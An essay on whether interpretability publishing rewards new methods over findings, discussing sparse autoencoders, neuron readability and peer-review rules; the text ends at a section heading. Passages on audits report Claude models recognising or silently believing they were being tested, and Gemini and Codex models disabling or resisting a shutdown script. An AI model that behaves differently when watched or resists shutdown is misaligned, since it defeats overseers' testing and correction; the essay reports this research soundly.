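# Publication incentives and the preference for new methods over findings in interpretability research

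## Methods, findings and the complaint about their balance

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Some researchers in the field complain that its publishing system favours new techniques over discoveries made with existing ones. They think the field has therefore built many tools but learned less than it could have about the models. Their complaint is mostly about decomposition methods, which split a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

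In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a human in understandable terms. They argued that it is needed because some goals cannot be completely specified. An engineer cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car must pass to be safe, so it helps to check the system's reasoning as well as its results.

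### Activations, features and latents

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The list at a given layer is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one value on each input. Researchers suppose that activations carry information about properties of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether a bracket is still open. The model's representation of such a property is called a feature. Models do not come with a list of their features, so researchers have to find them.

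The obvious method of checking which inputs make each individual neuron fire often works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, from an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review the usual explanation, called superposition, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature is a direction, and only a few features are active on any one input, a network can store many more features than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. Each feature then spreads over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

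A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. Researchers collect a large number of activations from a finished model and train a second, small network on them. The first half of the SAE takes an activation and assigns a strength to every unit, or latent, in a large dictionary, leaving nearly all of them at zero. Each latent also has a direction in the space of activations. The second half multiplies the directions of the active latents by their strengths and adds them up to approximate the original activation. Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping the number of active latents small. A researcher then reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and names it, for example "French" or "legal contracts".

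The SAE's training doesn't test whether the names given to its latents are right, or whether the model itself computes with the parts the SAE has found. Researchers hope that the latents, which are part of the SAE, match features of the model. Sharkey and colleagues regard sparsity as only a weak proxy for what researchers want.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), disputes the superposition explanation and attributes the messy neurons of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for inspecting it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where earlier studies had found almost none. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90 percent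 of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how broadly a single job is defined. The news site The Information, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, treats the research as contested. If Cammarata is right, a good deal of the work on SAEs was wasted because the networks were already clean, a reason unrelated to publishing.

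### Four kinds of paper

A method paper offers a new or modified technique. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains two language models together. One describes an activation in plain English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The method resembles an SAE with sentences in place of latents.

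A finding is a new claim about how a model works that could turn out to be false. Induction heads are a standard example. Given the text ABABA, a language model can predict that B comes next, and researchers traced this ability to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads look for an earlier A and work with others that attend to whatever followed it. If the model predicted B just as well with those heads switched off, that would count against the claim. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want every interpretability method to produce claims like this, which others can refute, reproduce and use to make predictions.

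A benchmark paper supplies a common test for comparing methods. AxBench (2025) covers steering, which means pushing a model's output towards some concept. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting and fine-tuning often did better on AxBench than the interpretability methods.

An application uses mostly existing techniques to solve a problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) highlight an example from the AI company Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found a misaligned behaviour rate of zero, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple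 subtraction.

Many papers belong to more than one kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their method to audit a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. AI agents using the method outperformed the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark. Such a demonstration in a method paper is a worked application, and much of the dispute is over whether every method paper should include one.

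### How the work reaches readers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. Authors submit a paper by a fixed deadline, a few anonymous reviewers score it, and the organisers accept a minority of submissions. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the big general conferences, and computational linguists publish at the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Conference workshops take shorter or less finished work after a lighter review. Most authors also post a preprint, an open copy that no reviewer has approved, often months before any decision.

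Interpretability developed partly outside this system. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the history of language model interpretability as that of two communities. The first was computational linguists, who had been analysing the insides of neural language models since at least 2016. They had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at the main ACL conference from 2020. The second community came largely from outside the discipline, and many of its members joined because they feared that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, over Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication altogether because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities. This second community has since begun to publish at the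 conferences.

Laboratories' own websites remain a major outlet. In *Circuits Updates*, on Anthropic's site, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, a modification of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The Jacobian lens averages over many positions in a text and weights them equally, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate estimate to each group and learns which groups to discard. It also borrows an improvement from another variant, the R-lens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's own evaluations, it surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. New variants of methods therefore also appear where no conference reviewer has asked for novelty,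 so peer review alone cannot explain all of them.

Publications matter because they are most of what a young researcher has to show. Universities and companies look at them when hiring, and funders look at them when awarding grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how such pressures have changed what people call their work: effective altruist charities have given millions in grants for "mechanistic" interpretability, students need advisors, and linguists who had long done similar research have adopted the word. This is decent evidence that incentives affect how researchers label their work, but much weaker evidence that they move researchers from findings to methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that promising SAE results from Anthropic in 2023 prompted a rush of further work, and they cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. But at least one of those only announced the release of trained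 SAEs for an existing model, and excitement could explain the rush as easily as career pressure.

### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

1. Publication venues reward new methods more than findings made with old ones.
2. Proxy metrics, such as an SAE's reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, let a variant show progress without answering any question about a model.
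3. Researchers therefore produce variants.
4. Other people reuse few of these variants to learn or do anything.
5. The field therefore misallocates its effort, and requiring a worked application in method papers would correct this.

A reader may accept some of these premises and reject others. Even if venues reward novelty and proxy metrics are uninformative, researchers may build variants for some other reason, such as enjoying the work or believing that a better decomposition would make every later question easier. How often people reuse the results can be counted without knowing those motives. Low reuse does not prove waste, since a field that has to try fifty tools to get one good one may be spending its time sensibly. The last premise combines a diagnosis with a remedy, and a reader could accept the diagnosis but expect the remedy to fail, for example because authors would add a token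 demonstration to satisfy reviewers.

The people who have pressed the complaint have mostly argued for parts of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim were worried about proxies. They saw researchers declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then present algorithms that optimise within that class. They wrote that this relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to compare models that are sparse in different respects. They accepted proxies once experiments with people had validated them. They also held that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution, so applied work has to succeed in its application and core methods work has to generalise across a variety of benchmarks. By that standard, a method paper would not need a worked application, so one of the complaint's earliest sources conflicts with its usual remedy.

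In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. Casper found four and judged that none of them connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, though Casper chose it by a rule. Casper also criticises researchers who score a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise, or who devise a new evaluation for each paper, which lets them pick measures that favour their technique.

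Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025 they wrote that they would have made faster progress by measuring themselves on concrete tasks than by tracking reconstruction and sparsity. This is strong testimony for the premise about proxy metrics, since they had used those metrics themselves and had no obvious reason to criticize their own work. It lends less support to the premise about venues, because the team also noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, and that bias would persist even if the rules of peer review changed.

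Orgad and colleagues criticised publication venues in May 2026, writing that papers can be accepted for methodological novelty alone. But they do not demand immediate practical results from every paper, and they accept much of the main objection, which they credit to the computer scientist David Bau: nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful, so the field needs curiosity-driven research. Sharkey and colleagues likewise think the field needs better methods as well as applications. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) sees rapid technical innovation and a fast-growing number of successes, which researchers outside the field still meet with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

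Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities without any change in what conferences reward. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components, but has shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that recent incidents of misbehaviour need investigating.

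## What counts as a finding, and whether a method needs one

A finding must be a claim about how a model works or behaves, not just about the researcher's tool. An experiment must be able to produce evidence against the claim. The claim must also be new, so a technique that recovers only what everyone already knew has not produced a finding. A finding doesn't have to be useful or come from a sophisticated technique.

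Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a finding that required very little technique. They gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before reaching the end. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), which suggested confusion rather than self-preservation. Gemini could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it seemed unsure which instruction came first. If so, a clearer prompt would fix the behaviour. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time. If it had kept disabling the script, their explanation would have been wrong. The claim covers only Gemini. The research group Palisade later found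 that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist after the same clarification.

### Demonstrations, facts about methods, and labels

Suppose a researcher trains a new kind of SAE on a language model and reports four results, of which only the last is a finding. First, training worked on a model with 70 billion parameters. Second, the reconstruction error is 10% lower than that of the best earlier SAE. Third, one latent activates most strongly on French legal contracts. Fourth, the model relies on that latent when it drafts a contract in French, since switching it off ruins the draft and switching off other latents does not.

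A report that training worked shows that the method runs. This has some value, since a tool that breaks on large models is of little use for studying them. Researchers also like to show that a new tool recovers a mechanism they already understand, which is a sensible check because they know the right answer. Researchers learn nothing new about the model from either exercise. Potts wants them to analyse problems that really matter, not just illustrate a method on toy problems and hope that someone else will put it to better use.

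The lower error is a fact about the method. Such facts are easy to mistake for findings because they can be new, important and open to refutation. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts nobody was looking for, but may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind. This claim is substantial and could be wrong, but it is about SAEs. A fact about a method can also be evidence for a finding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error. They take this as a sign that the error contains real structure from the model, not only interference between features.

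Until someone switches it off, the French latent is only a label. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain why labels mislead in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues point to work in which interpretability methods, including SAEs, gave plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have no learned mechanism to explain, but they still pass on some of the structure of their input. French and English words already differ in that input, so a latent could respond to French even in a random network.

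Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. For the French latent, a natural alternative is that an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights would contain one just as good.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it, and the circuit became the original illustration of superposition. Their interpretation implies that some later neurons do retrieve the car, but Cammarata now says that none of them read that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. Their picture of the circuit was accurate, but their explanation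 of it was a separate claim that needed its own test.

### Insights, actions and two kinds of contribution

Orgad and colleagues use a broader term, insight, which covers findings about how models represent or process inputs, explanations of internal mechanisms, and methods that clarify behaviour. A method paper can therefore offer an insight without a finding. They put more weight on the actions people take in response to insights. They define an action as a decision that somebody would not have made without the insight and that serves a purpose outside interpretability, so using one SAE to design a better SAE would not qualify. They call work actionable if its insights inform or guide such decisions.

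They grade actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps, from an untested suggestion to a systematic evaluation with a meaningful outcome outside interpretability.

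In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that the MLP layers of a language model, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately, work like a lookup table, in which a neuron detects a pattern and adds the information associated with it. They recommended no particular action, so Orgad and colleagues rank the work low on both dimensions. Other researchers then used the idea to build model-editing methods, which change a fact the model has stored by altering selected weights. These methods rank high on both dimensions because their designers specified the intervention exactly and measured its effects. Proposals for checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions fall in between, because they are concrete but untested. The low ranking of Geva's work is not a judgment of its eventual worth, since Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative for the field.

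Nanda, Engels and colleagues divide research differently, into contributions to understanding and contributions to methodology. The first add to what people know about a model, and the team would check them by testing non-obvious predictions. The second show which techniques are effective, and they need comparison with baselines. The team thinks most safety-relevant contributions are methodological, because it cares about future systems and most facts about today's models will not be directly useful for them.

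Their example is their own work on entity recognition. Using an SAE, they found that a language model represents whether it knows facts about the person or thing named in a prompt. Steering with this representation could change whether the model said that it didn't know. A researcher looking for directions with that effect would find many, but the team had searched without reference to refusing to answer, so they thought the connection was real. The result is relevant to hallucination, in which a model invents facts, but the team thinks it mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration.

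That ranking depends on the team's aims, and an engineer trying to stop a current model from inventing biographies might well reverse it. The team still needed the finding, because its argument for SAEs was that one of them had revealed something true that nobody had been looking for. Such a discovery is the obvious evidence to offer in a paper that recommends a tool for making discoveries.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

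Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8 percent, had an important result and no new technique. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the researchers found the direction they subtracted by recording the model's activations on prompts saying it was in a test and on prompts saying it was talking to a real user, then taking the difference. He calls such methods "incredibly stupid" and the work really impactful. More realistic tests were the obvious alternative, but Sonnet could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them.

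The finding is that the score of zero partly reflected the model's ability to spot a test. The experiment could have failed to support this, since the rate might have stayed at zero after the subtraction. The finding could still be false, because the subtracted direction may be mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have induced the bad behaviour rather than uncovered it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt that this happened but consider it important to check. They also regard today's alignment tests as highly contrived, so the 8 percent is a poor guide to how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use.

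The DeepMind team doesn't class this work as interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it rather than to understand it. The work still meets the definition of a finding, because people learned something new about Sonnet that Anthropic needed to know before releasing it. It didn't introduce a new method, so a reviewer looking for one would have had no reason to reward it.

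### Induction heads

Induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, are a finding that had no immediate use. Potts credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED. A state space model compresses the text so far into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The fixed-size memory makes it difficult to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next, so the discovery gave designers a specific ability to aim for.

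Potts lists the case without tracing the steps from discovery to design. The case counts as an action in Orgad and colleagues' sense only if the designers would have chosen differently without the discovery, which is hard to show for almost any basic research. The order of events still matters for the dispute over publishing, because a reviewer who insisted on a practical use in the original paper might have rejected it, while one who insisted on a finding would have had no objection.

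### Are neurons readable after all?

The October 2026 argument over Cammarata's essay is harder to classify. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, believes that most neurons have one main job. If so, researchers can study a network directly without first training a decomposition to stand in for it. Earlier measurements were evidence against this. In 2023 Anthropic scored neurons in a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

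Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and explains most of the remaining mess by recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from what it first detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the things it detects are unrelated.

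The essay made its case without a new decomposition method and appeared on a company website, yet it attracted more attention than most conference papers. According to The Information, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Specialists were less enthusiastic, and *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, relays three reactions. Potts said the post amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models, and that the post gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers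 had taken the claims too far.

Potts's objection was strong when he made it, because "already clean" is too vague for any experiment to contradict. Goodfire's supporting study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out a few weeks later. It set out three ways neurons could have proved intractable and tested each on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts.

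They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what each neuron does in the circuits it belongs to, and found that most have a single or dominant role. Finally, they had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could repair, at least where the neuron fires strongly. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

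These are findings, because any of the tests could have failed, but some tests were harder to pass than others. Random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a particular neuron, so 95 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus is more convincing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used. Interpretability is partly meant to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the descriptions should be accurate on gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A researcher should also learn more from them than from reading the prompt.

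All of the sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, which measured how many neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in error at 2.9 percent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, whereas Goodfire's model had needed under 8 percent of the neurons in its chosen experts. But the absolute number rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Tracing a single prediction in a bigger model therefore means reading more neurons, even if each one is perfectly readable.

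Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

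In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also report a finding with an obvious use: most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

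None of this answers Hilton, because a network could consist entirely of parts that people can describe individually and still perform a computation that nobody can follow. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. But the debate, which began with a hunch, now involves measurements that other people can repeat and dispute.

The episode gives mixed evidence for the complaint about publishing. Part of the claim was in print months before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. ICML 2026, a leading venue, accepted the paper even though this finding made a popular family of methods look less necessary. However, Arora and colleagues had also used the finding to build a new pipeline for tracing circuits, and it is unclear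 whether the reviewers would have accepted the finding on its own. New methods also helped produce the later results. Shone and Dunlap read neuron outputs with the Jacobian lens, and Tigges and colleagues relied on attribution tools and AI agents.

### The case for methods without findings

In each of these cases somebody learned something about a model. A method paper that reports no finding and no use needs a different defence, and a good one follows from the DeepMind team's own reasoning. If facts about today's models go out of date while techniques carry over to the next model, a technique may be the more lasting contribution. People who build tools well may also be poor at choosing questions, in which case it makes sense for them to publish the tool and leave the questions to others. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that developing better methods is a high priority, but they would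 like that work to start from a task on which the standard methods have already fallen short.

Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, argued more generally in a comment under the DeepMind post that nobody can tell in advance what will matter. Ngo was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, meaning a planned route from the work to some benefit in the world, because such a route is nearly impossible to identify beforehand for the most important breakthroughs. Ngo's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans they expected to pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, incremental steps. Both could be right if breakthroughs are rare but very valuable.

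David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, replied to the DeepMind team in a NeurIPS workshop talk, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He sorts the field's aims into three. Interpretability can catch models whose outputs differ from what they internally represent. It can teach people things that AI systems have learned and no human knew. And it can address old questions about what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that there is a second example of intelligence that scientists can take apart. Bau considers the second aim the most important, but his talk defends the third, scientific aim, which he thinks is worth pursuing even without a practical reason.

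The DeepMind team concedes that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. However, many researchers find curiosity-driven basic science the most appealing kind of work, so the team expects the field to do more of it than its value warrants. It therefore thinks the next researcher choosing a topic should probably lean towards the practical. The team offers this as an impression and admits that the oversupply is hard to judge.

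It also cites Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, as a group that does well by following its curiosity. The team tends to take an interesting question and experiment freely until it understands what is going on, and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind team regards Lindsey's team as unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could do well with so few constraints.

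### Galileo's telescope

Bau's main example is the telescope. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers were grinding fine glass into spectacles. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a tube with several lenses that made distant things look near, and it sold at once. Galileo heard of it in Venice the following June, built one within days without having seen the original, and soon raised the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. From a bell tower he showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

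The telescope story is a reasonably good defence of curiosity, though like any story about a famous success, it leaves out everyone who looked at something and saw nothing. It is a much weaker defence of publishing a variant with neither a finding nor a use. Lipperhey's spyglass was a new method, and customers wanted it immediately. Galileo's version was a variant, and he demonstrated it on a problem the senators cared about, with the unaided eye as the baseline. He had no practical purpose in looking at Jupiter, but doing so produced one of the best-known findings in the history of science.

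A reader of Bau's essay objected that even Galileo's use of the telescope was not idle, because he had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added more to the essay about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Another reader suggested that the telescope made the heavens interesting because it could settle questions that had been pure speculation.

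The research Bau cites from his own laboratory fits the same pattern. It consists largely of claims about models, such as where they store facts and how they represent meaning independently of language. One paper, from 2022, is about locating and editing facts in GPT models, and Orgad and colleagues cite the same line of work as an example of high concreteness and high validation.

One good defense of publishing variants is that better instruments make new findings possible. Galileo had to improve the telescope before he could use it as he did, since a twenty-fold telescope shows things that a three-fold one does not. Someone who had published only the better lenses would have helped astronomy. But people knew how to interpret magnification. A buyer could predict that the twenty-fold telescope would show a distant ship sooner, without waiting for anyone to look at Jupiter. When a paper reports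 only a better score, readers have to assume that the score also predicts what the method will show.

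## Novelty in the rules and habits of peer review

A reviewer who calls a paper novel may mean that its technique is new, that readers learn something new from it, or that it puts a known technique to a new use. An SAE with a new penalty is a new technique even if nobody learns anything about a model from it. The discovery of induction heads was new knowledge. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 put a simple subtraction to a new use and also produced new knowledge. According to the complaint, venues reward new techniques more than new knowledge or new uses.

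*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write reviews, makes similar distinctions, with separate labels for comments on the originality of a paper's problem, method, analysis and experimental setup. The typical criticism of a method's originality is that it is a straightforward modification of existing techniques. A reviewer who applied that criticism strictly would reject many SAE variants, so a preference for new techniques cannot by itself explain why researchers publish so many small changes to old ones. Authors also need to persuade reviewers that a small change matters, and reporting a lower reconstruction loss is an easy way to do that.

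### The written rules

The NeurIPS organisers tell reviewers in their 2026 guidelines that originality does not necessarily require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". The 2026 ICML instructions contain almost the same sentence and add that originality may come from applying ideas to a real use case. ICLR reviewers must judge whether a submission contributes new knowledge and enough value to the community, and may not reject it just because it falls short of state-of-the-art results.

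The ICLR guide also reprints two sample reviews, one leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. Both are of papers that propose a new reinforcement learning algorithm, and the favourable reviewer praises what could be "a significant algorithmic contribution". The guide gives first-time reviewers no sample review of a paper that makes a discovery with an old method.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, publishes a list of poor reasons for criticising a paper. The list includes unsurprising, negative or non-novel results, a method that is too simple, and failure to beat the best existing system. Reviewers who think they have seen a method before must name the earlier work, and since October 2024 authors have been able to report reviewers who don't. The scope explicitly includes reproductions and analyses.

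The organisers compiled the list from problems they had seen in reviews at past conferences, so it is also some evidence of what reviewers do. Another poor reason on the list is that a paper has no precedent in the literature, and the organisers remark that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish, so reviewers apparently differ in whether they penalise too little novelty or too much.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) goes furthest in relaxing the demand for novelty, and its editors state that the method under study need not be novel. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper needs convincing evidence for its claims and findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should generally assume that someone would. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* invites reproducibility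 studies, as well as applications of existing techniques that clarify their strengths and weaknesses.

TMLR's editors do consider novelty when they award distinctions. The journal's Featured Certification is for very good papers with significant and novel contributions, which would probably have earned a talk or a spotlight at a top conference. "Novel" could still mean new knowledge here, and the journal has a separate certification for reproductions. But an author can meet every condition for publication in TMLR and still not receive the distinction that a hiring committee would notice.

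Under their rules, all five venues accept new knowledge gained with existing methods. An author whose finding was rejected for lacking a new technique could cite those rules in reply. If the complaint is right, the problem is mostly in how people apply the rules.

NeurIPS makes two partial exceptions. Authors choose a contribution type for their paper, and although most choose the general one, there are also types for negative results and for work inspired by a particular use. A negative result has to contradict a popular belief, and the organisers describe the bar as high. A failed search for a mechanism in a model will rarely contradict one. A use-inspired paper has to meet a need that already exists outside the NeurIPS community, and if it applies existing methods, it should explain why they worked or failed, to guide the development of methods. An AI company's audit of its own chatbot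 might not qualify, since the people who need the audit are the sort who attend NeurIPS.

### Workshop calls

Specialist workshops are even more welcoming. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, the organisers asked for any paper that argued convincingly that it furthered the field, meaning that it advanced "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". They evidently meant this broadly, as they promised in a second announcement in August to take an expansive view of what furthering the field could mean. Taken literally, the definition would favour methods, which add to an ability, over findings, which add to what people understand.

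The NeurIPS workshop drew more than 600 people. Its successor at ICML 2026 was the third in a series that began at ICML 2024. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes a programme meant to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches and to share knowledge of "emerging methodologies". Within a year, the organisers had moved from a general test of merit to naming the dispute between these approaches as a theme. The abstract still mentions new methods specifically, but not findings.

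BlackboxNLP, the older workshop from computational linguistics, is more even-handed. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* lists explanation methods, open-source tools and changes to model architecture, along with questions about the models themselves, such as how they memorise text and whether they represent particular linguistic properties. The workshop also welcomes opinion pieces. A researcher with a finding and no new method can therefore submit it there, though a workshop paper usually counts for less on a CV than a paper at the main conference.

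### What reviewers reward

Reviewers sometimes complain when a paper contains no new technique. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) collects remarks about novelty from reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. One reviewer dismissed a paper on detecting objects in three dimensions as "primarily procedural integration of existing components". But the reviewer also found the paper lacking in analytical insight, so a good analysis of the existing components might have been enough. Another paper was praised for defining a completely new research problem.

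*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examines ICLR 2025 reviews of 182 papers, chosen because the reviewers had discussed novelty at length. Some reviewers concentrated on methodological innovation, while others judged the whole system and adjusted their expectations to the maturity of the field. *Are We Truly Innovating?* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 reviews from leading AI venues, describes judgments of originality as opaque and inconsistent. An author with a finding may therefore do well or badly depending on who reviews it, which is a hazard, but a different one from a consistent preference for methods.

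The closest thing to a direct measurement of how novelty relates to acceptance comes from ICLR, which asked reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to score technical and empirical novelty separately. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) compared these scores with the conference's decisions, using the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on each scale among those on which reviewers strongly agreed. On the technical scale, 93.5 percent of the papers were either high-scoring and accepted or low-scoring and rejected. On the empirical scale, 97 percent were.

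The score for empirical novelty predicted decisions slightly better than the score for technical novelty, which is weak evidence against the crude complaint that reviewers care only about new techniques. Both scales covered significance as well as novelty, and Liu and Zhai conclude that the scores are closely tied to a paper's overall quality. Reviewers who like a paper probably score it higher on everything. The samples also cover all of machine learning, and include only papers at the extremes. Papers with a high empirical score and a low technical one would be more informative, but neither sample isolates them.

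### Counting papers by type

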